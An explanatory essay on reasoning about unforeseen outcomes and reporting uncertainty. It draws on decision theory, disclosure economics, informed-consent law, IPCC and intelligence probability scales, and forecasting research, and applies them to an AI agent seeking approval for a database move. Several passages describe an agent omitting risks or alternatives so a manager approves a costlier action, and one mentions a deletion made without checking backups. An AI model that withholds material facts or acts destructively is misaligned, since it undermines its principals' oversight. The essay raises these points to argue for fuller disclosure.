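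The probability they leave for unseen outcomes may also be too small. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, conference slides on the same experiments, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) report that when a new colour appeared, students gave that colour and the remaining unseen colours a higher total probability than they had just given to all unseen colours. Some increase makes sense, because a new colour is evidence of variety. But psychologists have often found that people give a vague category less probability than they give its parts in total when those parts are named. An estimate such as "Other problems: 5%" could be too low for the same reason.

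The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a limit to the rule. People kept the old ratios when the new situation still contained parts of the old one, but when the whole regime might have changed, they eventually dropped their old beliefs and formed completely different ones. An agent that finds one forgotten link on a familiar server is in the first case. If it finds that the server isn't the one described in its instructions, its old ratios are probably useless.

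### A probability for something nobody can describe

In Karni and Vierø's first model, people never expect another discovery, however many they have already made. The model therefore leaves out anyone at level 4b of the planners' scale, who knows only that they don't know. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014, published in 2017) added one more outcome to the list, "none of the above", written x. A person gives x a probability and a value, and the value expresses how much they fear or welcome the unknown.

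Their example is a choice between two medicines. The old one has been in use for years without side effects. The new one did better in trials but may have side effects that nobody has seen yet. The value of taking the new medicine is

P(success) u(success) + P(failure) u(failure) + P(x) u(x),

where P is the person's probability for an outcome and u is its value to them. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, that the old medicine succeeds 60% of the time, and that the new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% of the time and leads to something unforeseen 10% of the time. The old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1 u(x). The new one is better unless u(x) is below −1, meaning that the patient thinks an unknown side effect would be further below failure than success is above it.

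Such fears can show up in people's behaviour. Someone might bet that the new medicine is more likely to work than the old one and still take the old one. They would have no reason to do this if they thought success and failure were the only possible outcomes, so Karni and Vierø treat this pair of choices as a sign that a person is aware of their own unawareness.

Savage's method infers values from choices among all conceivable acts. If his omelet table had a column called "something else", those acts would include one that delivers "something else" for certain. No act can do that, because if only familiar things happen, there is nothing new to deliver. Karni and Vierø therefore allow an act to deliver "something else" only in states where something new turns up.

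A discovery can change the probability of x in either direction. Suppose an agent gives 0.72 to a successful move, 0.08 to a failed copy and 0.2 to x, and then discovers the billing clash. It may decide that the clash accounts for most of what it was missing, give it 0.15 and lower x to 0.05. Or it might conclude that it knows the company's systems less well than it thought, give the clash 0.15 and raise x to 0.25. This second response leaves 0.54 and 0.06 for the old outcomes, still a ratio of nine to one. Karni and Vierø compare the first response to exploring the Earth, where each new region left fewer to find, and the second to discovering the structure of DNA, which raised questions nobody had thought to ask. When a third colour appeared in an urn with four, 56 of 85 Warwick students lowered their estimate for unseen colours and 16 raised it. Lowering it is sensible for an urn of 100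 marbles, where every new colour leaves less room for others, but a company's software has no such limit.

Knowing that surprises are possible doesn't always make people value a prospect less. In the German experiment, students who knew that new balls might arrive asked for about 137 tokens to give up their first draw, while the others asked for about 110. People tend to set high selling prices for uncertain prospects, which may explain part of the gap. The students also couldn't lose money, because every ball carried a prize, but the surprises that matter in an approval request are mostly losses.

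Theorists disagree about whether one number can describe the unknown, just as they did about Ellsberg's urns. In Asen Kochov's model, someone who knows that their picture of the world is incomplete has a set of probabilities instead of one. Simon Grant and John Quiggin assume that people can't say how likely surprises are and can only sort actions by whether a surprise would be good or bad. Any action open to a bad surprise then ranks below every action that isn't, however remote the surprise. That seems too strict for most purposes, since nearly everything an agent does on a live system could go wrong in some unforeseen way. Karni and Vierø's model doesn't have this problem, but it only describes the probability a person already gives to x and can't show whether that probability is well founded.

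### Unknowns that differ between actions

In the 2017 model, the unknown has the same value whatever the action. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022), an Aarhus University working paper, drops this assumption. Vierø points out that someone may expect pleasant surprises from using AI in radiology and nasty ones from using it in warfare.

Assigning a single value to the unknown can make sensible people look inconsistent. Suppose a hospital manager chooses a new scanning tool over an old one with equally good known results, hoping for unexpected discoveries. The unknown must then be worth more than the known results. The same manager keeps the old payroll system instead of an equally good new one, fearing unexpected trouble, so the unknown must also be worth less. No single value fits both choices, much as no single probability fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's problems.

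Vierø lets people divide the unknown into kinds, such as "something good" and "something bad". In the example of deciding whether to get vaccinated, the known outcomes are staying healthy and falling sick. If the unknown counts as one more outcome, each of the two actions has three possible outcomes, which makes nine states. Someone who separates good surprises from bad ones sees four possible outcomes for each action, which makes sixteen states.

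An outsider can check that something new has happened, but not whether someone had expected it to be good or bad, or how they feel about it now. Surprises also don't always turn out as people expect, as with Viagra, which came from a side effect that researchers noticed while testing the drug for something else. A company could therefore tell an agent to stop if anything happens that is not on an agreed list, and both sides could check whether it had obeyed. An instruction to stop if anything unexpectedly bad happens would be much harder to enforce, because the two sides may disagree about what is bad.

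### Estimating the chance of a new kind of event

A good record of past events can supply a probability for surprises. Alan Turing developed a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a hosting company has logged 40 incidents during database moves. It sorts them into kinds and finds 8 kinds that have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is

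(kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of incidents) = 8/40 = 20%.

To see why, we can take one incident out of the log and check whether the other 39 include one of the same kind. For 8 of the 40 incidents they don't, so each of those 8 would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest. If the next incident comes from the same source, the chance that it will be a surprise should also be about 8 in 40. The method doesn't require anyone to describe the new kind of incident, so it avoids a difficulty that the statistician Sandy Zabell raised in a passage Karni and Vierø quote: "there are no old beliefs for the new to cohere with."

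The 20% is the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, not the chance that the next move will cause such an incident. If 5% of moves lead to an incident, only about 1% will lead to one of a new kind. The estimate also doesn't measure how much damage a new kind of incident would do.

The estimate depends on the incidents being independent and coming from a process that hasn't changed, so a log of moves between old servers is a poor guide to moves into a new cloud service. The log must also include every incident, or at least a fair sample, though it can't include harm that nobody noticed. With only 40 incidents, the estimate is also rough, and the true chance could easily be 10% or 30%.

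The estimate also depends on what someone decides to count as a kind of incident. If the company sorts its incidents into only "lost data" and "interrupted service", and each has happened several times, the estimate is zero. If it sorts them by exact error message, nearly every incident may be unique, which would put the estimate close to 100%. The manager can therefore learn very little from the figure unless the agent also gives the categories.

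Even with sensible categories, the list can be incomplete when the estimate is zero. A Warwick student who had seen only three colours, each at least twice, would get an estimate of zero for a fourth. But a colour with 12 marbles out of 100 has about a 2% chance of not appearing in 30 draws.

### Why silence usually gives bad news away

An agent may know of a danger that its principal has never considered. Arguments published in 1981 by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom suggest this shouldn't matter, because people who hide bad news give it away by keeping quiet.

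Suppose that used cars are worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000 or $4,000, in equal numbers. Each seller can prove what their car is worth or say nothing, but can't lie. If every seller said nothing, buyers would pay the average, $7,000, so the owner of a $10,000 car will prove its value. Buyers then know that a silent seller has one of the three cheaper cars, and offer $6,000. The owner of an $8,000 car now does better by proving its value, which lowers the offer for silent sellers to $5,000. The owner of a $6,000 car then does the same. Only the owner of a $4,000 car has nothing to gain from proof, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's car is worth $4,000.

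By the same reasoning, a manager could assume the worst about any failure rate that an agent leaves out, and an agent that wanted approval would then report every rate except the worst. The argument holds only if the agent can easily prove the rates it reports, and if the manager knows that there is something to ask about and that the agent has the figure.

### When the listener does not know what to ask

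In later work on games between players with different awareness, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showed that the argument can fail when the listener is unaware of something relevant. Suppose a buyer has never heard that floods can ruin a car's wiring. The seller proves that the engine is sound and doesn't mention that the car spent a week under water. A buyer who knew about flood damage would take this silence as an admission, but this buyer doesn't notice it because the seller has answered all of the buyer's questions.

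A suspicious buyer can ask, "Is there anything else I should know?" This helps if the seller is honest, but a "no" gives the buyer no specific claim to check. Competition may help more, because the owner of a car that has never been in a flood has a reason to say so. After hearing this once, the buyer will wonder about every seller who doesn't mention floods. A manager who hears from only one agent lacks that protection.

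The argument can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. An agent may leave out the billing clash because it judged the clash unimportant, or because the approval request has no space for it. The manager is as unlikely to notice the omission as if it were deliberate.

Principals can also be unaware of actions. Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni studied a principal who decides which actions an agent may choose from. The agent knows more than the principal about how well the actions would work, and knows of some actions that the principal has never heard of. They found conditions under which the agent does best by leaving the principal unaware of useful options. A principal who knows of fewer alternatives expects restrictions on the agent to do more harm, and so allows it more freedom.

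A simplified example shows how this can happen. A company has a faulty server, and the fault is equally likely to be minor or serious. The contractor will do the biggest job the company allows. The costs below include the bill and any remaining damage.

| Job | Cost if the fault is minor | Cost if the fault is serious | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the software | $1,000 | $20,000 | $10,500 |
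| Replace one part | $4,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Rebuild the server | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

A company that knows about all three jobs will forbid the rebuild, and the contractor will replace the part. If the contractor never mentions the part, the company must choose between a patch and a rebuild, and it allows the rebuild because that is cheaper on average. The company pays twice what it needed to, although everything the contractor said was true. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the agent also knows which action suits the situation, which gives the principal a better reason to leave the agent some choice.

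An AI agent that asks the manager a yes-or-no question about moving the database can narrow the manager's choice in the same way, even if the agent has no bill to inflate.

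## How human advisers must report what they do not know, 1981 to 2026

A principal who doesn't know what to ask needs an adviser who must disclose information without being asked. Medical researchers in the United States have worked under such a rule since 1981. They must get a volunteer's informed consent before experimenting on them, and the rule lists what they must tell the volunteer first.

### Foreseeable and unforeseeable risks

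*General requirements for informed consent* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) requires researchers to describe any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts. Where appropriate, they must also say that the treatment may involve risks "which are currently unforeseeable" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) and promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect the volunteer's willingness to continue.

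The first duty covers both risk and Knightian uncertainty, because people can foresee a harm without knowing how likely it is. It doesn't require probabilities, so a consent form can list headaches and strokes without showing which is more common. The second duty is to admit awareness of unawareness, meaning that there may be harms no one has foreseen, which Karni and Vierø wrote as the outcome x. The third allows for the list of harms to grow after the volunteer has agreed.

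People can disagree about what researchers must disclose even when the harm is well known. Between 2005 and 2009, American researchers assigned 1,316 extremely premature babies to a lower or higher oxygen level, both within the range doctors normally used. More babies died at the lower level (19.9%, against 16.2%), and more survivors had severe eye disease at the higher level (17.9%, against 8.6%). In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections objected that the consent forms had not properly warned parents. The study's defenders replied that babies outside it faced the same dangers.

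In later draft guidance, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) said that the known risks of standard treatments generally count as risks of a study if they differ from the risks some participants would face outside it. An AI agent choosing between two standard ways to move a database is in a similar position. A manager who would rather lose an hour of service than a day of data still needs to know how the two differ.

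### What a warning about the unforeseeable conveys

Every experiment has some unforeseeable risks, so a sentence that admits this can't help anyone tell a dangerous experiment from a safe one. A drug trial in London is an example.

On 13 March 2006, doctors at Northwick Park Hospital gave six healthy men a new antibody, TGN1412, that nobody had taken before, and gave two more men a placebo. The dose was a five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. The six men given the antibody were all ill within 90 minutes and later had multiple organ failure, as the BMJ reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. They survived, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to the NZ Herald.

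Nobody could have told the men how often the drug harmed people, because the researchers had only animal and laboratory results and no earlier human cases to count. The British drug regulator later said that "apparently adequate preclinical testing" had not predicted the reaction, BioWorld reported. If that is right, the men faced something close to ignorance, and an honest consent form could have added little to the American sentence about unforeseeable risks.

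It could have added more. The regulator also described TGN1412 as a new class of antibody, designed to stimulate the immune system instead of dampening it. Transplant doctors had known since the 1980s that OKT3, another antibody acting on the same family of immune cells, could trigger a dangerously large release of signalling chemicals. Someone could have named this kind of reaction beforehand without knowing how likely it was, so it was closer to Knightian uncertainty than to ignorance. Someone could also have named a weakness in the safety evidence, which relied on monkeys. In 2010 British researchers traced the failure to a type of immune cell that carries the drug's target in humans but not in the monkeys used for the tests.

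The warning "this drug switches on the immune system, a related drug has made patients very ill, and our evidence comes from monkeys" gives a volunteer something to ask about, which "there may be unforeseeable risks" does not. But the longer warning is easier to write in hindsight, and the researchers had some reason to think such a low dose would be safe.

A promise to pass on new findings wouldn't have protected the men either. Doctors dosed them about ten minutes apart, and the first symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, so most of the men had already received the drug before there was any finding to pass on.

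Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, led an inquiry that made 22 recommendations. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* lists cautious dosing, better sharing of information and regulators' access to independent experts. Applied Clinical Trials mentions information from unpublished trials, which can replace one company's ignorance with knowledge of a risk that another company has already seen. The inquiry also recommended that researchers dose one person first and wait before dosing the next.

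Most of these measures change how researchers run a trial, and few change what the consent form says. This seems the right response to ignorance, because waiting limits the damage from a harm that nobody has listed. Waiting doesn't prove that a drug is safe. If the true chance of a severe reaction were 39%, there would still be about a 5% chance that six people in a row would escape it. But if the doctors had waited after the first man, they would probably have injured one person instead of six. An agent could likewise move one customer's records and wait a day before asking to move the rest.

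### What an agent must volunteer in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarised agents' duties in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which American courts often follow although it isn't a statute. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. This duty doesn't cover facts that the agent has a stronger duty to keep secret for somebody else.

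The words "should know" cover facts the agent did not check. A human contractor who deleted the PocketOS volume without reading where the backups were could hardly have used the excuse that nobody had told them. The duty also applies even if the principal asks nothing, so it helps where Grossman and Milgrom's argument about silence fails. The repair contractor who never mentioned that one part could be replaced would probably have breached the duty, if it was legally the company's agent and not just a firm selling repairs.

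Under section 8.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent buying supplies from its own firm. The consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knew them or didn't want to hear them. By that standard, many approvals that coding agents now collect would count for very little.

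The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so these duties don't bind a coding agent directly. The duties also concern facts, and nobody can have a duty to supply an unknowable fact. But if an agent has not looked at the billing system, that is itself a fact, and a manager would want to know it.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar limit. Companies that make high-risk AI systems must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Read literally, this definition leaves out harms that someone can foresee but can't put a probability on, though the word "foreseeable" suggests that lawmakers meant to include them. Companies don't have to write a statement about unforeseeable risks like the American one, but they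 must monitor their systems in use and assess any further risks that the data reveal.

Limiting a legal duty to what is foreseeable is fair, because a court can't reasonably punish a company for omitting something nobody could have thought of. The same limit is less suitable for what an agent tells its principal, because the manager isn't trying to assign blame and may want to know that the agent's list is probably incomplete. The Act also governs what a company documents about a whole product, which is very different from a message about one action on one server.

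### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

Rules about foreseeable harm determine what an adviser must mention but give little guidance on how to describe a harm whose probability is unclear. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for 195 governments, has a detailed method for this. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales.

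Likelihood is a probability expressed in set terms, each covering a fixed range. Confidence is a judgement about how well the evidence supports a finding, from "very low" to "very high". Authors base it on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). They may not treat confidence as a probability. The distinction between likelihood and confidence is close to Keynes's distinction between a probability and the weight of evidence behind it, although his weight did not include agreement.

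Authors also may not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. The phrase is for outcomes with a probability of 33% to 66%, so it fits drawing a red ball from Ellsberg's half-red, half-black urn but not from the one whose mix is unknown.

The guidance has six levels, from quantities that are poorly understood to quantities with a full probability distribution. The right-hand column below applies them to how long the database move would interrupt billing.

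| What the authors know | What they should report | The same for the database move |
|---|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | The evidence and agreement, without a confidence level, and what would push the result either way | "Billing could get faster or slower, depending on how it finds the server." |
| The direction of the effect | Confidence if possible, and why they don't expect the opposite | "Billing will stop for a while, but we can't say how long." |
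| The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, and any assumptions | "The interruption will last hours, not minutes." |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, and what sets its limits | "It will last one to six hours, if the backup works." |
| A probability | The likelihood, normally only with high or very high confidence | "There is a 4% chance of more than six hours." |
| A full distribution | The distribution, including the extremes | "Half of similar moves took under two hours, and one in a hundred took over eleven." |

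The upper four rows mostly describe Knightian uncertainty, and the lower two describe risk. An author who can't support a probability can still report several useful things before resorting to "unknown". No row covers an outcome missing from the list, although Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty from an incomplete understanding of a system.

The panel's 2021 sea-level projections show why both scales are useful. The panel projected, with medium confidence, that seas would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. Someone who sees only the first statement and builds a sea wall for 1.01 metres may not realise that "likely" leaves up to a one-in-three chance of a rise outside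 that range.

One suggestion in the advice is that each author write down an estimate alone before discussing it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The advice is also to consider giving both the chance of an outcome and the chance of avoiding it, because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

The panel had not replaced this guidance by early 2026. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which organisers prepared for a February workshop and which the panel has not endorsed, still refers authors to the 2010 note. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* describes long-standing complaints that authors apply the scales inconsistently and that the differences between them are unclear. Klaas Miersch and colleagues have since proposed more detailed instructions for one field, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty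 guidance for climate policy evaluation*.

### The intelligence standard

American intelligence analysts work under a similar rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as Intelligence Community Directive 203, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them, though climate authors often put the two side by side.

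The two organisations also use the same words for different probabilities.

| Term (climate panel / intelligence) | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
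| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Suppose an agent tells the manager that a billing clash is "very unlikely". Approving would save $5,000, but a clash would lose $50,000, so the manager breaks even at a 10% chance of a clash. On the intelligence scale, "very unlikely" could mean a 5% chance, at which approving gains $2,500 on average, or a 20% chance, at which it loses $5,000. On the climate scale, the phrase favours approval. A manager who has seen neither table can't tell which scale the agent means, and a percentage would have been shorter to write.

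The rest of the directive is more useful for approval requests. Analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old or missing information. They must state any "linchpin" assumption in an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong, much as Jain and colleagues propose for load-bearing premises. Where appropriate, they must name signs that would change their judgement, and they must say when a judgement differs from an earlier one. They may not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the chance of being wrong. Without such a rule, an agent could protect itself by calling every probability unknown.

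The standards are weakest on confidence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found that the 2007 version never defined the confidence levels, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. The 2015 version suggests what confidence may rest on but doesn't define "high" or "low" either. The US Intelligence Community dates the latest approval of the standards to June 2023. Amendments since 2015 have dealt with annual training and the office that hears analysts' complaints, and have left the probability bands unchanged.

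### Five levels of doubt about one figure

In 2011 the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the sociologist Hauke Riesch offered a way to find out what is wrong with a particular number. They distinguished five levels of uncertainty in an analysis. For a claim that 4% of database moves fail, the levels would be:

1. The outcome. The 4% is right, but nobody knows whether this move will be one of the failures.
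2. The parameters. The log is short, so the true rate might be 1% or 10%.
3. The model. Two engineers disagree about whether the billing system reads from the old server.
4. Known inadequacies. The agent knows that the log leaves out moves that staff abandoned halfway.
5. Unknown inadequacies. The analysis is wrong in some way that nobody has noticed.

The first level is risk and the fifth is ignorance. The second and third are Knightian uncertainty, unless someone is willing to assign a probability to each rate or each engineer's account, as Savage would. The fourth is the easiest to leave out, because an agent may not know how much the missing moves would change the 4% and so have no number to report. It can still tell the manager about them in one sentence.

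Doctors and medical reviewers use a checklist called GRADE to judge flaws in evidence. As the IPCC material describes it, reviewers check whether the studies are biased, whether they contradict each other, whether they address a different question, whether their estimates are imprecise, and whether unwelcome results went unpublished. They then rate the evidence from high to very low. Using monkeys to draw conclusions about people would count against a study under the third check. A log of moves between much newer databases would have the same flaw as evidence about moving an older one.

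### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Advisers sometimes leave out their doubts because they fear that admitting them will lose people's trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants read a factual figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it might be somewhat higher or lower.

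People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words. The range reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all, while the words reduced it more. An adviser who has a range therefore has little reason to hide it. But the experiments used figures about the present state of the world. They also measured trust, and someone deciding whether to approve a dangerous action may need to trust the figure less.

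People also misread probabilities expressed in words. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from climate reports. Readers took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range was printed beside the term, and an agent could easily include such ranges.

Admitting that evidence is poor seems to have a larger effect. In two experiments, Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some learned that the evidence was low quality, some that it was high quality, and some heard nothing about its quality. Those who learned it was low quality trusted the information less than those who heard nothing, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and thought eye protection less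 effective. In one experiment, they were also less willing to wear it than those who learned the evidence was high quality.

People who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence responded much like those who were told it was high. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, by contrast, buyers assume the worst when a seller says nothing. If managers respond as these people did, they will trust an agent's "4%" as if good evidence supported it, even when the agent's log has few entries and the agent doesn't mention this. The loss of trust among people told that the quality was low seems a reasonable response to bad news, so it is a poor reason to withhold such news.

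Audiences probably also differ in how much uncertainty they will tolerate. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026) reports a test in which American readers saw articles about brain imaging that stressed either its uncertainties or its promise. It suggests that trust depends on whether the uncertainty matches what a knowledgeable audience will tolerate. For example, a database engineer may expect caveats that would alarm the head of sales.

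### Uncertainty cues in AI answers

Experiments with AI systems give less encouraging results, partly because many of the cues are poor. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. Some saw a standing disclaimer, some saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and some saw reasoning without an explicit answer.

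These measures made people follow bad advice less often, but generally had the same effect on good advice. Highlighting had the least effect of the three and worsened people's impressions of the system. Only the disclaimer helped people better judge when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. That is surprising for a warning that is the same every time, though its effect may wear off for someone who sees it hundreds of times a week.

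People can also rely on cues instead of checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared cues attached to different parts of an answer. Marking single words made people agree with the AI more often, while marking the relations between things made them look up less elsewhere and rely more on the model and its cues. A reader may reasonably assume that somebody has checked an unmarked passage. *More is not better*, a 2026 study of visual cues by Victor Ojewale and colleagues that Benk and Sokol cite, gives a similar warning in its title and calls trust calibration fragile.

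Users may like a cue that doesn't help them decide. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted answers in which every phrase was coloured by how likely it was to be factual, and found them easier to check than plain text. But the colours only rate what an answer states, and the danger in an approval request often lies in what it omits. Every phrase in "move the customer database to the new server" could be marked as likely to be factual even if nobody had considered the billing system.

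UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which people judged how likely a model's answers were to be right. Changing the wording to reflect the model's own confidence made their judgements more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An agent that pads a request with background may therefore gain approval without giving people better grounds for it.

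In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), most participants preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence", though many thought a confidence figure wasn't enough on its own. Several changed their minds about what the AI's confidence referred to during a single interview. In an approval request, "90% confident" could mean that the move has a 90% chance of working, that the agent is fairly sure it has understood the instruction, or that it trusts its log of past moves. A manager can use the figure only if the agent says what it refers to.

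## Forecasting records and what language models know of their own limits, 2011 to 2026

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy found it encouraging. A percentage would have prevented the misunderstanding, though Knight might have questioned the basis for the 30%, since nobody had a record of similar invasions. Researchers can test whether such estimates are informative by collecting many of them and comparing them with what happens.

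### Forecasts of events that happen once

IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran forecasting tournaments on world politics from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers who gave percentage forecasts on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) analysed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

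They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A 60% forecast that a president will be ousted scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.189, and the "superforecasters", the top 2% each year, averaged 0.093.

Beating 0.25 doesn't prove much, because anyone who notices that most dramatic events don't happen can do it. Friedman and colleagues used a better test. They sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each with the midpoint of its category and scored them again. With three categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. If people can only tell "likely" from "unlikely", this rounding shouldn't make the scores worse. It might even improve them, since it pulls overconfident forecasts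 towards the middle.

| Forecasters | Seven official intelligence terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The figures show how much the Brier score worsened on the median question. Most of the averages are higher, up to 562% for superforecasters with two categories. The largest averages exaggerate the damage because a very good score can double without becoming bad.

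Rounding forecasts to the seven terms that American intelligence analysts must use loses surprisingly little accuracy, because the outermost bands are narrow (1–5% and 95–99%) and preserve the distinctions that good forecasters make near 0% and 100%. Superforecasters lost much more accuracy with seven equal categories, which group together everything below about 14%. Most approval requests concern harms in that range. If the break-even probability of a billing clash is 10%, a manager should approve a move with a 1% chance of a clash and refuse one with a 13% chance, but an agent that calls both chances "remote" hides that difference.

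Extra precision in extreme forecasts is useful only from forecasters with a record of accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the most extreme forecasts into equal categories, superforecasters' scores worsened by 32% on the median question, while those of forecasters as a whole improved by 0.5%. The skill also seems partly teachable. Forecasters who had an hour of probability training, or who worked in a team, tended to make finer useful distinctions between probabilities. Education, numeracy and reasoning tests predicted almost nothing once the analysts accounted for accuracy.

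Nobody in the tournament forecast in words. The analysts converted percentages into categories afterwards, which is a weakness because people who have to choose between "likely" and "very likely" might think differently. But the conversion also assumed that readers know exactly which range each word covers, and Kennedy did not, so using words probably loses more information than the analysis suggests.

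### What the tournaments leave unanswered

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a long dispute over whether unique events can have probabilities. Some people deny it, and others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on the choice of reference class. Forecasting tournaments make it hard to maintain that a probability given for a one-off event is meaningless, though they don't settle what a probability is. They also support Knight's idea of judging an estimate by the estimator's past predictions, since tournaments do this on a large scale.

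However, before anyone could forecast a question, someone had to write it precisely enough for a judge to score the answer later. The forecasters therefore never had to think of the possible events themselves. A superforecaster might give an excellent probability for "Will the move break the billing system?" but not have thought to ask the question.

People also made their forecasts only 76 days, on average, before the question closed. This short horizon matters more for a reservoir that has to last until 2090 than for a database move, whose effects mostly appear within days.

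A good record over many questions also doesn't show that any single forecast rests on good evidence. A forecaster may say 20% on one question after studying a country in detail and 20% on the next from a hunch, and the Brier score averages the two together. The manager who can wait a day for a rehearsal still needs to know whether this 20% comes from detailed study or a hunch.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

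AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, on the kinds of questions in ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasts. Some of its questions are generated from data series, such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In an earlier round, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found superforecasters modestly ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model they had tested (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

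In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that superforecasters normally rely on. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute that made the comparison also warned that it becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were forecasting or copying, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had followed the market prices it saw almost exactly (a correlation of 0.994). Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Those forecasters included the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that the AI systems were worse than them. But a principal can't count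 on an agent having a market price to work from, because no market quotes one for whether a particular company's billing system will break tonight.

Contests with fresh human forecasts give similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from luck. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing companies, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August.

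An approval request needs a conditional forecast, such as "If we move the database, will the billing system fail?" Conditional questions are harder than ordinary ones such as "Will the billing system fail this week?" Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that they thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, and they are preparing a better test.

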